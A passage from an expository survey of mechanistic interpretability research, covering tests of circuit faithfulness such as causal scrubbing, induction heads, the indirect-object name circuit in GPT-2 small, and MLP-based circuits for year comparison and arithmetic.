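The published circuits did well on the looser tests, which compare each circuit with random ones. The circuits for names and years were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's edges. Ablating any of the four circuits also did more damage than ablating a random set of edges of the same size from the rest of the model. However, damage is an unreliable measure on its own. When the ablated outputs were replaced with outputs from corrupted prompts, ablating the circuit for names or years did more damage than ablating the entire model. This did not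 happen with zero ablation.

### Failures hidden by the average

A circuit may match the model on average because it does too well on some prompts and too badly on others. To look for the worst prompts, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, sampled a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts for each of three circuits. They used resampling ablation and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's.

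| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Years | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

With natural logarithms, if the full model is certain of its answer, a divergence of 0.59 means that the circuit gives the same answer a probability of 55 per cent, and a divergence of 8.83 means about 0.015 per cent.

The prompts on which the name circuit does worst look ordinary. In one, Brandon and Rachel have fun at the garden, and Rachel gives a kiss to someone. The full model predicts "Brandon", but the circuit predicts "Rachel" with high confidence. The circuit did especially badly on sentences about kisses and necklaces. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, but they did not identify any. The circuit for years was much more robust, and its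 top predictions were all valid years even on its ten worst prompts.

Some of the failures may come from the ablation rather than from missing components. The name circuit predicted the repeated name in all ten of its worst listed cases. In three of these, the corrupted prompt happened to contain that name too, so the replacement outputs could have carried it into the prediction. The same problem affects a harsher test, in which the corrupted prompt also had a different object and place. This raised the name circuit's mean divergence from 0.59 to 5.15. The harsher test is fair in that the published explanation gives no role to the object or the place, but it also gives the model more information about an unrelated scene.

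Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso propose reporting the maximum and the high percentiles, and using them in the search for circuits. They calculate that 1,049 independent samples are enough for the sample's 99.5th percentile to be at least as high as the true 99th percentile with a probability of 95 per cent. Researchers can also inspect the prompts on which the circuit does worst to see what it lacks.

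### Right components, wrong roles

The tests so far check which components belong to the circuit, but not whether the descriptions of those components are correct. Swapping the descriptions of two heads would not change the circuit's faithfulness, completeness or minimality. Conversely, a researcher can describe three heads correctly and still have an unfaithful circuit because other heads are missing.

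Causal scrubbing, from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), also tests the components' roles. It requires a hypothesis with three parts: a graph of the model's computation, a graph of a simpler algorithm that a person can understand, and a mapping from each step of the algorithm to a part of the model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a general theory of when such an algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network.

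Suppose a model receives three numbers and has to decide whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A of the model checks the first number, part B checks the second, part C is irrelevant, and part D combines the results of A and B. To test this, we can run the model on (5, 6, 7) but replace the output of A with its output on (8, 0, 4). The first number is greater than 3 in both inputs, so if A only checks for that, the model should perform as well as before. We can also replace the output of C with its output on any input, since C should have no effect on the answer.

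The full procedure makes all such replacements at once:

1. Pick a random input and start from the model's output.
2. For each part that feeds into the current one and has a role, draw a random input on which the corresponding step of the algorithm gives the same result.
3. For the parts without a role, draw any random input.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the parts further back, until every path reaches the input.
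5. Run the model with these replacements and record its performance, then average over many repetitions and compare with the original model.

Causal scrubbing is stricter than a faithfulness test, which leaves the components inside the circuit untouched. It also replaces those components' outputs with others that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. And it checks the connections between components, because if only the heads outside a circuit are ablated, the heads inside can still influence each other through connections that the hypothesis does not include.

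Treating connections more strictly can by itself lower a score considerably. Variengien, who co-wrote the paper on the name circuit, found that the circuit kept only 50 per cent of the logit difference under causal scrubbing, and 22 per cent when the hypothesis specified the paths more narrowly. These tests did not resample outputs according to the heads' roles. Part of the drop from 87 per cent comes from using resampling instead of mean ablation, and the results varied greatly between prompts.

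Redwood Research applied the full method to a small transformer that classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The hypothesis was that two heads check whether the sequence starts with an open parenthesis and contains equal numbers of both kinds, while a third head checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The score was 88 per cent when the hypothesis included details of how the first two heads work, 84 per cent when it included details of the third instead, and 72 per cent when it included both. A more specific hypothesis permits more replacements and therefore has more ways to fail, so a high score for a vague hypothesis is weak evidence.

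The method can also help researchers improve a hypothesis. For induction heads in a two-layer model, a simple hypothesis recovered only 35 per cent of the performance. Redwood Research raised this to 86 per cent by revising the hypothesis in several ways, such as letting the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one.

A high score does not prove that the roles are right. If every first number above 3 in the dataset were also odd, causal scrubbing could not distinguish whether part A detects large numbers or odd ones. An incomplete hypothesis can also score too well if it omits components that make the right answer less likely, because scrubbing them removes that effect. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis wherever this changes the result most, which would expose such omissions.

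Few researchers have adopted causal scrubbing. In a later review, Buck Shlegeris, one of its developers, said this was because the method is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad. He thinks the explanations are in fact bad, and doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful one for anything larger than a toy model. He recommends judging methods that use a model's internals by how well they perform on practical tasks.

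## Circuits made of attention heads: repeated text and indirect objects

Researchers have worked out two circuits of attention heads in particular detail. One continues text that has appeared before, and the other predicts the right name at the end of the sentence about Mary and John. Both make their predictions by copying a token from earlier in the prompt. The name circuit also includes the kind of heads that continue repeated text.

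### How induction heads continue repeated text

The name "Dursleys" occurs several times in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used as a sample text. Their models read the end of the name as two tokens, "urs" and "leys". After the name has occurred once, a model can predict "leys" after "urs" by repeating what came next the first time. In general, if token B follows token A early in the text and A then occurs again, the model predicts B. Two heads in different layers do this together:

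1. At the first "leys", a previous-token head attends one position back, to "urs", and writes a vector that encodes "urs" into the residual stream at "leys".
2. At the second "urs", an induction head in a later layer scores the earlier positions. Its QK matrix gives a high score to any position where the previous-token head has written the current token, so the head attends to "leys".
3. The induction head's OV matrix copies the token at that position, which raises the logit of "leys".

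A standard one-layer model can't do this, because its heads read a stream that holds only each token and its position. The stream at "leys" contains nothing about "urs" until an earlier head copies that information there. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues also saw signs of a second mechanism, in which an early head attends from the second "urs" to the first and copies the first one's position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it.

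The rule doesn't depend on what A and B are, so researchers can easily test it by repeating a sequence of random tokens. Nothing in the training data predicts the second half, so a model can get it right only by copying from the first. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that, on such a sequence, attends to the token that followed the current one last time it appeared (prefix matching) and raises the attended token's logit (copying). Heads do both to varying degrees, so the number of induction heads in a model depends on a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.3 on its induction score, *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts 13 to 15 in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, so even simple copying involves many more heads than the two described above.

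### From repeated text to in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues also proposed, much more broadly, that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They used "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones because it has more text to draw on. They measured this improvement by comparing the model's loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true next token) at the 50th and 500th tokens. In most of their models, the loss was about 0.4 lower at the 500th token, so the true token was typically about 1.5 times as probable there.

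Their first evidence came from watching 34 models during training. In models with more than one layer, the gap between the two losses grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in a short window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads formed in the same window. Predictions on the *Harry Potter* paragraph changed as expected if the heads were responsible. The models got better at predicting "Dursleys". They got worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. One-layer models did not form induction heads or show the improvement.

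Two things that appear together may share a cause, so the researchers changed the architecture to make induction easier. They let each head mix the key at position j, the vector that the head matches against the current token, with the key at the position before:

k′ⱼ = s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns in training. A head can now match on the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models showed the sudden improvement too, and deeper models showed it earlier in training.

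The strongest evidence comes from ablations, which cover only small models. In attention-only models of up to six layers, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. Small models with MLPs also lost some, but Olsson and colleagues considered this only suggestive evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning, since MLPs and heads may produce it jointly. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, the largest of which had about 13 billion parameters. For those, the evidence is the timing, based on only about 15 snapshots per model, and examples of heads that do more than literal copying. One such head matched sentences with their translations in other languages. Another sorted phrases such as "March fish" and "blue cherry" by category, with about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier phrases of the right kind. The most plausible alternative,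 according to Olsson and colleagues, is that heads in different layers may start to work together in many ways at that point in training, and induction may be just the most visible of them.

Later ablations in larger models support the narrower claim that copying patterns depends on induction heads, which are defined by roughly this behavior. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zero-ablated all induction heads in three models while they predicted synthetic token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads did little harm.

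Heads other than induction heads seem to matter more for learning a task from examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested twelve models, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on prompts containing ten solved examples and one new case. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples illustrate. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts for one task and patched the average into prompts with shuffled answers. A head scored highly if this made the right answer more probable. Few heads ranked in the top 2 per cent on both measures, but heads that scored high on one tended to score fairly high on the other. To separate the two effects, they ablated induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion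 parameters, this did about as little harm as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the induction heads still did considerable damage.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. In models above 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads reduced the gap between the losses on early and late tokens more than ablating function-vector heads did, as Olsson and colleagues would predict. But that gap doesn't track how well a model learns from examples. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and change during training, so a description of a head may hold for only one stage of training.

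Removing an MLP can also hurt copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) zero-ablated the top induction head in small open models, then the MLP in the same layer. In Pythia-70m, removing the head lowered a score for completing copied text by 1.41, and removing the MLP lowered it by 2.16. Removing a whole MLP from a six-layer model also takes away a good deal of its general ability, so the comparison doesn't show that the MLP does the copying. It does show that even when removing one head has a large effect, removing another component can have an effect just as large.

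### Tracing the name circuit backwards

The next word in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be "Mary". Predicting it is called indirect object identification, because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. A model can solve this task by listing the names in the sentence, dropping any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small carry out this procedure.

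They traced the heads backwards from the output by path patching, and ran further experiments to test what each new group of heads does.

**Name movers.** Wang and colleagues first patched the direct path from every head to the logits. Patching three heads caused a large drop in the logit difference: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero). At the final "to", these heads give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. The more they attend to a name, the more their output raises that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. To test the OV matrices separately, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time for each of the three heads, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. This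 is good evidence for the role because it tests what the heads copy without relying on where they attend.

**S-inhibition heads.** Wang and colleagues patched the paths from earlier heads into the name movers' queries to find what directs the name movers' attention, and found four heads that mattered. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". They named the four heads S-inhibition heads because these heads inhibit attention to the subject of the sentence. The S-inhibition heads are active at the final "to" and attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51.

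The S-inhibition heads could pass on which name to avoid, or that name's position in the sentence. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues wrote altered prompts in which they changed the repeated name, swapped the two names in the first clause, or did both. They then patched the heads' outputs from the altered prompts into the original one. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

| Signal patched in | Original name | Random name | Other name |
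|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | 3.55 | 2.45 | 1.77 |
| Other position | −0.99 | −1.96 | −3.16 |

Changing the position lowers the logit difference by 4.4 to 4.9, and swapping the name lowers it by about 2, so the model relies on both but much more on position. Reversing both gives "John" a higher logit than "Mary", by almost as much as "Mary" normally leads.

Wang and colleagues did not determine exactly what the position signal encodes. They suspected it was the distance between the two Johns, since adding words before the sentence made no difference. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which breaks each layer's output into finer features, found that the signal encodes whether the repeated name came before or after the "and" in "Mary and John". Patching from prompts that shared almost nothing with the original except this order preserved 93 per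 cent of the logit difference, measured against zero ablation. All fifteen original templates contain two names joined by "and", so the model may use a different signal in sentences without such a phrase. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) also reports that the mechanism differs subtly depending on which name comes first.

**Duplicate-token and induction heads.** The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" but pass on the position of the first. Some earlier head must have brought this information to the second "John". Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values picked out four candidates. Two of them, which Wang and colleagues called duplicate-token heads, attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two attend to "went", the token after the first "John", as induction heads would. On repeated random tokens, the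 first pair ranked among the three heads that attend most to an earlier copy of the current token. The second pair ranked among the five best at prefix matching, and both also copied the tokens they attended to.

An induction head at the second "John" would ordinarily promote "went" as the next word, which doesn't help with this task. In the name circuit, its output seems to point to the earlier position of "John". To check this, the researchers patched the outputs of both groups from prompts with a different position signal. This caused at least 88 per cent of the fall in logit difference that they got from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching from prompts with different names in the same positions caused less than 8 per cent of that fall. The experiment shows what information the heads carry but not how they extract it, and Wang and colleagues lacked the time to check the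 weights further. They later added three heads that act through the S-inhibition heads' keys. These have less distinct attention patterns, and the researchers called them "fuzzy" versions of the same two groups.

**Previous-token heads.** Induction heads depend on an earlier head that records, at each token, which token came before it. Patching into the induction heads' keys at "went" revealed two such earlier heads, 2.2 and 4.11. On random text, no other heads in GPT-2 small attend as strongly to the preceding token.

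**Negative name movers.** In the first experiment, patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference. These heads attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the heads' OV matrices, the heads scored 98 per cent on the copying test, compared with 12 per cent for an average head. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads make the model less confident and so limit its loss when it is wrong.

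**Backup name movers.** To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They repeated the path patching on the ablated model and found that heads with little influence before had become the main contributors. They chose eight of these, using a threshold of a 2 per cent effect, which they admitted was arbitrary. In the intact model, four of the eight behave like weak name movers and two copy both names about equally. One favours the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. The negative heads also contributed to the recovery, because they opposed the right name less and 10.7 began to favour it. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup behaviour came from dropout, a training method that switches off random units and so encourages redundancy. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*,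 Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue instead that most of these late heads already oppose the name movers before any ablation, and that ablation only releases them.

The table lists the seven classes roughly in the order in which the model runs them.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
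| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies |

### How much the 26 heads account for

With every head outside the circuit mean-ablated, the circuit has a logit difference of 3.10, which is 87 per cent of the full model's 3.56. Removing the S-inhibition heads from the circuit lowers its logit difference to 0.24, removing the duplicate-token heads lowers it to 0.60, and removing the previous-token heads lowers it to 1.31. Removing the negative heads raises it to 4.07. Some individual heads, mostly backups, change the logit difference by little more than 1 per cent of the full model's value.

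Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit of thirteen heads, which left out the backups, the negative heads and the three fuzzy ones. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the larger circuit's, so faithfulness alone would not justify including the other thirteen heads. The reason to include them is completeness. When the researchers removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, the small circuit performed much worse than the model, while the large one stayed close to it. But the greedy search, which had found an incompleteness of up to 3.09 in the large circuit, found cases about as bad in the small one. The extra heads therefore account for the most obvious redundancy in the model but leave much unexplained.

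The 26 heads are 18 per cent of the model's heads but only 1.1 per cent of its pairs of heads and token positions. The second figure falls as the sentence gets longer, even though the explanation gets no simpler. A prompt of 50 tokens would have 7,200 such pairs, and the same 26 would be 0.36 per cent of them. Counting by position does show that the previous-token heads matter at "went" and hardly anywhere else, but 18 per cent is the fairer measure of how much of the model one has to understand.

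### Prompts built to mislead the circuit

If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should do worse when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the prompt. The longer prompt is still easy for a person, but GPT-2 small rated the wrong name as more likely in 23.4 per cent of cases, compared with 0.7 per cent without the insertion. Its logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the error rate was only 0.4 per cent, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors.

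This prediction about the model's behaviour was derived from its internals, though Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit, given enough effort. The result is also evidence against the procedure they describe, because a model that discarded every repeated name would have no name left to output, but GPT-2 small still preferred the right one about three times out of four.

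Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on prompts of this kind, and it did better than the model. When the name "Mary" occurred twice, the model's logit difference was 2.12 and the circuit's was 2.72. When it occurred three times, the figures were 1.23 and 3.17, which gives a faithfulness of 259 per cent.

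The high scores were an artefact of the ablation. To isolate the circuit, researchers ablate every path outside it, including the paths into the duplicate-token heads from any name except the second "John". This does no harm on the original prompts, where only "John" is repeated. On the new prompts, the full model detects two repeated names and has to choose between them, but the isolated circuit can detect only the repetition of "John", so the ablation in effect supplies the answer.

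Nainani and colleagues then searched for the circuit again on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads. They added only ten connections for the second "Mary" and another ten for the third. With these, the circuits reached 77 and 78 per cent of the model's logit difference. The choice between two repeated names seems to depend largely on word order. The model does better when "Mary" comes first, and head 2.2, one of the previous-token heads, attends mostly to whichever name appears first. The original study had identified the right heads but not all of the connections between them, and its three-step procedure describes their behaviour only on prompts with a single repeated name.

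### What the explanation leaves out

Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running because only heads move information between positions and because ablating any one MLP after the first had little effect. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found the same after further training on the name task. But when Wang and colleagues ablated all the MLPs after the first together, the logit difference dropped to −1.1, so the wrong name had a higher logit than the right one. Nobody has described what these later MLPs contribute to the task. Ablating the first MLP alone also put the wrong name ahead. Researchers usually treat the first MLP as an extension of the embedding because it processes each token before most heads read it.

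In newer models, the MLPs may be harder to leave out of an explanation. Li and Subramani ran automatic searches over heads and MLPs together on six tasks, including the name task. For the two Gemma 2 models, one search method found circuits that were 93.5 and 98.5 per cent MLPs. A second method found rather different circuits, so these shares depend partly on the search method. They still make it doubtful that an explanation using only heads would work as well in these models as it seems to in GPT-2 small.

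The circuit also explains only how GPT-2 small chooses between the two names. On average, the model gives the right name a probability of 49 per cent, so about half of the probability goes to other continuations, such as "the" or "his". Wang and colleagues do not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

### Reusing and repairing the circuit in GPT-2 medium

If every task had its own circuit, a full collection of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for heads shared by the name task and a task called Colored Objects. Each Colored Objects prompt gives a solved example, then lists three items, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 small is poor at this task, so they used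 GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads.

They first repeated the search for the name circuit in the larger model, GPT-2 medium, and found all the main classes of heads. Negative movers in GPT-2 small work against the right answer, but the one in GPT-2 medium helps the model, because it attends only to the second "John" and lowers the logit of "John". This was the most important head in their path patching.

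The circuit for the colour task begins and ends in much the same way as the one for the name task. Duplicate-token and induction heads at the word "pencil" in the question attend back to its first mention, and mover heads at the end copy a colour. In the middle, the name circuit has S-inhibition heads that steer the movers away from a wrong answer, while the colour circuit has three "content gatherer" heads that bring information about the question to the final position and steer the movers towards the right answer. When Merullo and colleagues stopped these three heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6 to 35 per cent, about the same as choosing among three colours at random. Doing the same to three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9 per cent.

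For each task, they kept the top 2 per cent of heads at every stage of path patching. This gave 32 heads in all, and both tasks used 25 of them (78 per cent). The other seven were three inhibition heads and the negative mover, which only the name task used, and the three content gatherers, which only the colour task used.

Merullo and colleagues improved the model by intervening on the four missing heads. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but chose the right one only about half the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours instead of concentrating on the wrong ones. The negative mover attended mostly to the first token of the prompt, which usually means a head is idle. When the researchers forced all four heads to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours, accuracy rose from 49.6 to 93.7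 per cent, and no answer that had been right became wrong.

The intervention tests the circuit but is not a usable repair, because it requires knowing which colours are wrong. Part of the gain is unsurprising. The negative mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong colours is bound to help, and this change alone raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent. The result for the three inhibition heads is more informative. Changing only those heads raised accuracy to 81.5 per cent, though their direct effect on the logits was too small to explain the gain. As expected from the name circuit, the movers attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

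This is stronger evidence of reuse than the 78 per cent overlap, which is hard to interpret without knowing how much any two circuits share. Li and Subramani found that circuits for different tasks in newer models overlapped by 56 per cent on the same measure, largely because the same MLPs appeared in all of them. Merullo and colleagues counted only heads and reported almost no overlap between the name circuit and a published circuit for comparing years in GPT-2 small.

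## Tasks that depend on MLPs: comparing years, arithmetic and factual recall

The induction and name circuits copy an answer that is already in the prompt, so researchers could explain much of both without looking inside the MLPs. In many other tasks, the answer isn't in the prompt, so the model has to compute it or retrieve it from its parameters. Researchers have closely studied three such tasks: comparing years, doing sums and recalling facts. In all three, heads bring information together at one position, and MLPs do much of the remaining computation.

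### Comparing years in GPT-2 small

The prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" should continue with a number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how GPT-2 small does this. They wrote 10,000 such prompts, with 120 different nouns in place of "war", and used only years that the tokenizer splits into two pairs of digits. Because many answers are acceptable, they did not compare two logits but added up probabilities. If s is the start year and y the predicted end year, the score is

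probability difference = P(y > s) − P(y ≤ s)

GPT-2 small averages 81.7 per cent. The probability it assigns to possible end years rises sharply just after the start year and falls 15 to 20 years later, perhaps because few wars or pilgrimages in its training data lasted longer.

To find the components, Hanna and colleagues used path patching with corrupted prompts in which the start year ends in 01. Almost any year is later than 1701, so a component given the corrupted prompt also raises the logits of years that are too early for the original prompt. The last four MLPs (8 to 11) and head 9.1 had the largest direct effects on the logits. An MLP can't take information from earlier positions, so the researchers next patched the paths into the MLPs to find the heads that supply the start year. The finished circuit has seven heads and four MLPs. When every path outside the circuit was given the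 corrupted prompt, the circuit scored 72.7 per cent, about 89 per cent of the full model's score. When they corrupted only the circuit, the score fell to −36.6 per cent.

At the end of the prompt, the heads attend to the start year. Multiplying their output by the unembedding matrix, a technique called the logit lens, gives the start year as the top token. The same technique shows that MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of all years after the start year, while MLP 11 raises those of roughly the first fifty years after it. MLP 8 works mostly through the later MLPs. Corrupting its direct path to the logits lowered the score by 14 per cent, while corrupting its paths through other MLPs lowered it by 39 per cent.

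Hanna and colleagues then patched each of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10. Most had almost no effect, and none of the important ones computes "greater than" alone. If aₙ(s) is the activation of neuron n for start year s, and uₙ(y) is the amount by which its fixed output vector raises the logit of year y, the MLP's direct contribution to year y is

Σₙ aₙ(s) · uₙ(y)

The start year changes the size of one neuron's effect but not its cut-off. Adding several neurons together can move the cut-off from 32 to 57. Suppose one neuron raises all years after 50 and is active when the start year is below 50, and a second raises all years after 75 and is active when the start year is below 75. For 1732 both are active, and the model favours years after 50. For 1760 only the second is active, and the model favours years after 75. More neurons with cut-offs in between would make the boundary more precise. The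 real neurons are less regular, since each raises some years and lowers others, but the ten most important together already give a rough version of "greater than".

It remains unclear how the neurons get the right activations. The vectors that enter the MLPs lie along a curve in order of start year, which suggests that the model represents years as quantities. However, deleting the dimensions that contain this curve hardly changed the score, and removing all linearly readable information about the year from the heads' outputs only lowered it to 64.7 per cent. The MLPs might instead store a list of later years for each start year. Tests on other prompts are inconclusive. The circuit also works for a price that "ranges from $1732 to $17", which a list for wars alone would not explain. But it also becomes active on "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where GPT-2 small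 wrongly predicts later years. When the prompt is "1732 is smaller than 17", the model repeats 32.

### From operands to answer

*A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) found that attention and MLPs play similarly separate roles in arithmetic. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan asked GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, questions such as "How much is 25 plus 7?" They then replaced the output of a whole attention layer or MLP at one token position with the output from a question with different numbers. The largest effects came from the first MLP at the number tokens, attention in layers 11 to 18 at the last token, and the MLPs around layer 20 at the last token.

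This shows where something relevant happens, but not whether a component there carries the numbers or the answer. To find out, Stolfo and colleagues patched between questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Since the answer doesn't change, patching a component that carries only the answer should have little effect, while patching one that carries the numbers should still have an effect. The attention layers had their largest effect in the same place as before. The late MLPs at the last token had accounted for 40.2 per cent of the MLPs' total effect (on a log scale), but now accounted for only 4.4 per cent. Three other models showed similar drops. This is strong evidence that the late MLPs produce the answer, and it does not depend on interpreting any attention pattern.

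The same layers also contribute to other tasks, but through different parts of their output. Stolfo and colleagues ranked the 4,096 output dimensions of the MLP in layer 19 by their effect on each task and compared the top 400. Sums written in digits and sums written in words had 50 per cent of these dimensions in common. Sums shared 22 or 23 per cent with questions that only require finding a number in the prompt. They shared 9 to 10 per cent with factual questions, which is the overlap expected by chance.

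Stolfo and colleagues treated each attention layer as a unit. In *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) studied the 1,024 heads of LLaMA2-7B individually. They patched in activations from sentences that make no sense as sums, such as "42 nothing 34 is equal to", and found that fewer than 5 per cent of the heads had a notable direct effect on the right answer's logit. Some of these heads attend to the numbers and others to the operator. Ablating the top heads lowered accuracy by about 70 per cent, while ablating random heads changed it by no more than 2 per cent.

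They then trained only the top 32 heads, about 1 per cent of the model's parameters, on mathematical problems and compared the result with training the whole model. The table gives percentage accuracy on four sets of mathematical problems and two general tests, MMLU and CSQA.

| LLaMA2-7B | GSM8K | AddSub | SingleEq | SVAMP | MMLU | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.6 | 30.5 | 65.4 | 34.7 | 46.0 | 59.8 |
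| All parameters trained | 24.6 | 53.7 | 68.2 | 50.3 | 40.5 | 54.0 |
| 32 heads trained | 27.4 | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.8 | 46.4 | 59.6 |

Training 32 heads did better on three of the four mathematical sets and did not harm the model's general abilities. This result is useful, but it is weaker evidence for the analysis than it appears, because Zhang and colleagues varied only the number of top-ranked heads and didn't test whether 32 other heads would have done as well. Changing so few parameters may also preserve general abilities whichever heads are trained.

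### Many partial rules

Neither study explains how the late MLPs compute the answer from the two numbers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) examined the neurons of Llama3-8B on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The model's tokenizer treats every number up to 1,000 as one token, so the model has to produce the whole answer in a single step.

Six heads, together with the MLPs, were enough for addition, subtraction and division, but multiplication needed twenty. Three of the heads appear in the circuits for all four operations, and each copies one token (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the end of the prompt. From layer 16 onwards, a linear classifier could read the right answer from the vector at the last position. In these later layers, about 200 neurons per MLP (1.5 per cent), or about 3,200 in total for each operation, were enough to reproduce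 most of the model's performance.

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and found recognisable patterns. One neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to the remainder after division by some small number, to particular digits, or to the two numbers being equal. The researchers call these partial rules, which the model applies all at once, a "bag of heuristics".

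Four such rules show how this can produce the answer 158 for 226 − 68. The rule for results between 150 and 180 comes from the real neuron in layer 24, and the other three are invented examples of the same types. In this example, each rule adds 1 to the logit of every number that fits it.

| Candidate | 150 to 180 | 130 to 160 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 when divided by 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
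| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 152 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 155 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **158** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **4** |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 178 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Only 158 fits all four rules, and none of the rules requires knowing the exact answer in advance. The rough sizes of 226 and 68 give the range of the result, their last digits give its last digit, and their remainders give its remainder. The rules also overlap, so 158 still fits best if any one rule other than the last-digit rule is removed. Without the last-digit rule, 152, 155 and 158 fit equally well.

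Ablations in the real model show the same kind of overlap. When Nikankin and colleagues zeroed all the neurons of one rule, accuracy on the sums that fit the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other sums fell less. In a second experiment, they used the rules to predict which neurons matter for a particular sum and ablated those. This reduced accuracy much more than ablating the same number of neurons from rules that did not apply. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The second experiment is the better test of the explanation, because the researchers chose the neurons without measuring their effect on that sum.

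The explanation is incomplete. A neuron counts as following a rule if the rule covers at least 60 per cent of the sums that activate it most, and 9 per cent of the important neurons fit no rule. The explanation also does not account well for the model's mistakes. Sums that the model got wrong had more applicable neurons than those it got right, and these neurons added only slightly less to the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues describe when each neuron is active and what it promotes, but not how the weights produce that pattern from the two numbers. They suggest that the first MLP helps, since some of its neurons respond to properties of a single number, such as being greater than 100 or ending in 8.

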